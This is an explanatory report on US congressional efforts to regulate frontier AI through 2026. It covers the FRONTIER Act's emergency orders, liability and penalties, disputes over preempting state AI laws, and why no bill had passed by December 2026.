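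Under one clause, federal officials could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders. This would bar them from repeating the June action against Anthropic on that ground, though they could still claim a different one. The act would thus create a new federal power and limit one the administration had improvised.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), by the editor of Transformer, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than under existing law. This was an unfriendly reading of a leaked draft, but it is still a reason to be careful with AI companies' general endorsements of regulation, because a company can support a federal law partly to restrain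 the government.

### Liability

Liability determines who pays after a disaster, and it can also affect how carefully companies act beforehand. California's SB 1047 included liability, but Newsom vetoed it. The Senate draft would partly revive the idea with a duty of care, which usually lets a court judge whether a company took reasonable precautions. It was not clear from Stan's account whether victims could sue or only the government could.

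The FRONTIER Act instead relies on penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, which the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general could seek. The summary describes no right for victims to sue. In October a House Democrat proposed a separate draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Because the measures are separate, Republicans can oppose the lawsuits Democrats prefer without rejecting safety testing.

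*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, warns that existing legal protections for makers of military equipment could also shield AI companies from liability, even for failures they should have foreseen. Under the proposal, the government would set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, modelled partly on the safety levels for biological laboratories. Examiners working inside the companies would then check the safeguards for each level.

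### Preemption

Republican leaders first sought to override state AI laws without putting federal rules in their place. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI regulation as part of Trump's budget bill. The Senate's version tied it to federal broadband money. On 1 July senators voted 99–1 to remove the provision, with only Tillis voting to keep it. Even Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it.

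The vote is strong evidence that the moratorium was unpopular, but it does not show agreement about catastrophic risks from AI. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who offered the amendment, worried about children online and about musicians whose voices AI can imitate. Governors and state attorneys general from both parties had defended their own authority. Senators also did not have to decide whether to accept preemption in exchange for strong federal rules.

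House leaders then failed to get a similar provision into the annual defence bill, and Trump turned to an executive order in December 2025. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court, directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, and put some of the states' broadband funding at risk. Because the order could not cancel a state law by itself, Trump also asked his staff to draft legislation for Congress that would override state AI rules, with exceptions such as child safety.

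Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that under the June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan, states would lose the power to regulate AI development for three years. In exchange, the federal government would take over the kind of safety rules that California, New York and Illinois had passed, which Trahan's office said would be "federalized". Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum. His group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state.

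In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who favours federal regulation, considered the compromise draft the best federal plan yet for the safety of frontier models, but thought its broad preemption made it harmful on balance. Industry groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

By July the sponsors had narrowed the clause. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements on developers for catastrophic risk. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases. The July summary gives no end date, but Roll Call was still describing a three-year limit in September. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* acknowledged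 the improvement but still opposed preemption. The group also complained that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

This clause creates a problem for the bioterrorism argument. Broad preemption threatens state laws on bias, deepfakes and children, so supporters of those laws have many reasons to resist it. The narrower version mostly spares those laws but overrides the state rules on catastrophic harm, the only binding ones that address AI-enabled weapons. A senator who cared only about weapons would have to decide whether a federal law with audits and emergency orders justified losing those state rules and the states' freedom to improve them.

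On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The same day Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, published the outline of the SAFE AI Act with Celeste Maloy of Utah and Don Beyer of Virginia. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to write their own safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy took this position after the White House had opposed a Republican AI safety bill in Utah's legislature earlier that year.

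Preemption therefore splits each party. Three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which includes a clause preempting state laws, and a Republican helped lead the alternative, which would let states go further. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak, so a deal over a stronger one remains possible. Most voters in both parties wanted states to be able to act until Congress did, but few were likely to base their vote on the issue.

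### What Congress had enacted and what awaited the next one

By early December 2026 none of these proposals had become law. Congress had passed the Take It Down Act against fake sexual images and the restrictions on investment in Chinese technology and on Chinese biotechnology companies, but it had not required AI developers to test their models for biological weapons, hacking ability or loss of control.

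Much of the delay came from leaders who controlled the calendar. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and FRONTIER Act sponsor, wanted a committee vote in September with new language on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. But Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before its six-week election recess, and Trump dismissed the fears as a hoax. In the Senate, Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before August to focus on child safety. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Republican, saw no proposal ready for a vote. Thune was unsure whether the bill he was writing would get "any traction".

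Solender noted that Congress tends to cooperate after a crisis, as it did on infrastructure and gun safety following the pandemic and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. The July breach was less severe than those. It led to bills, letters and press conferences but didn't force leaders to make time for a vote.

All pending bills, including the DNA screening bills, expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027. The party balance will then matter mainly for which bills reach the floor. In September Lieu privately asked Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won back the House, and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries cited Trahan's work as an example of what the party was doing on AI. By December Democrats were weighing changes to the Senate filibuster, which only a majority can make. Cantwell, who published her own framework for catastrophic risks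 in October, would normally be next in line to chair the Commerce Committee if Democrats held the majority.

Under those plans, Trump would keep his veto until January 2029. An AI law would need either his signature or the two-thirds of both chambers required to override him, which would take dozens of Republican votes. Cruz, Hawley, Obernolte, Maloy and Moran had each endorsed some version of federal oversight, but they had not agreed on one, and the Senate draft and the SAFE AI outline conflict on state law.
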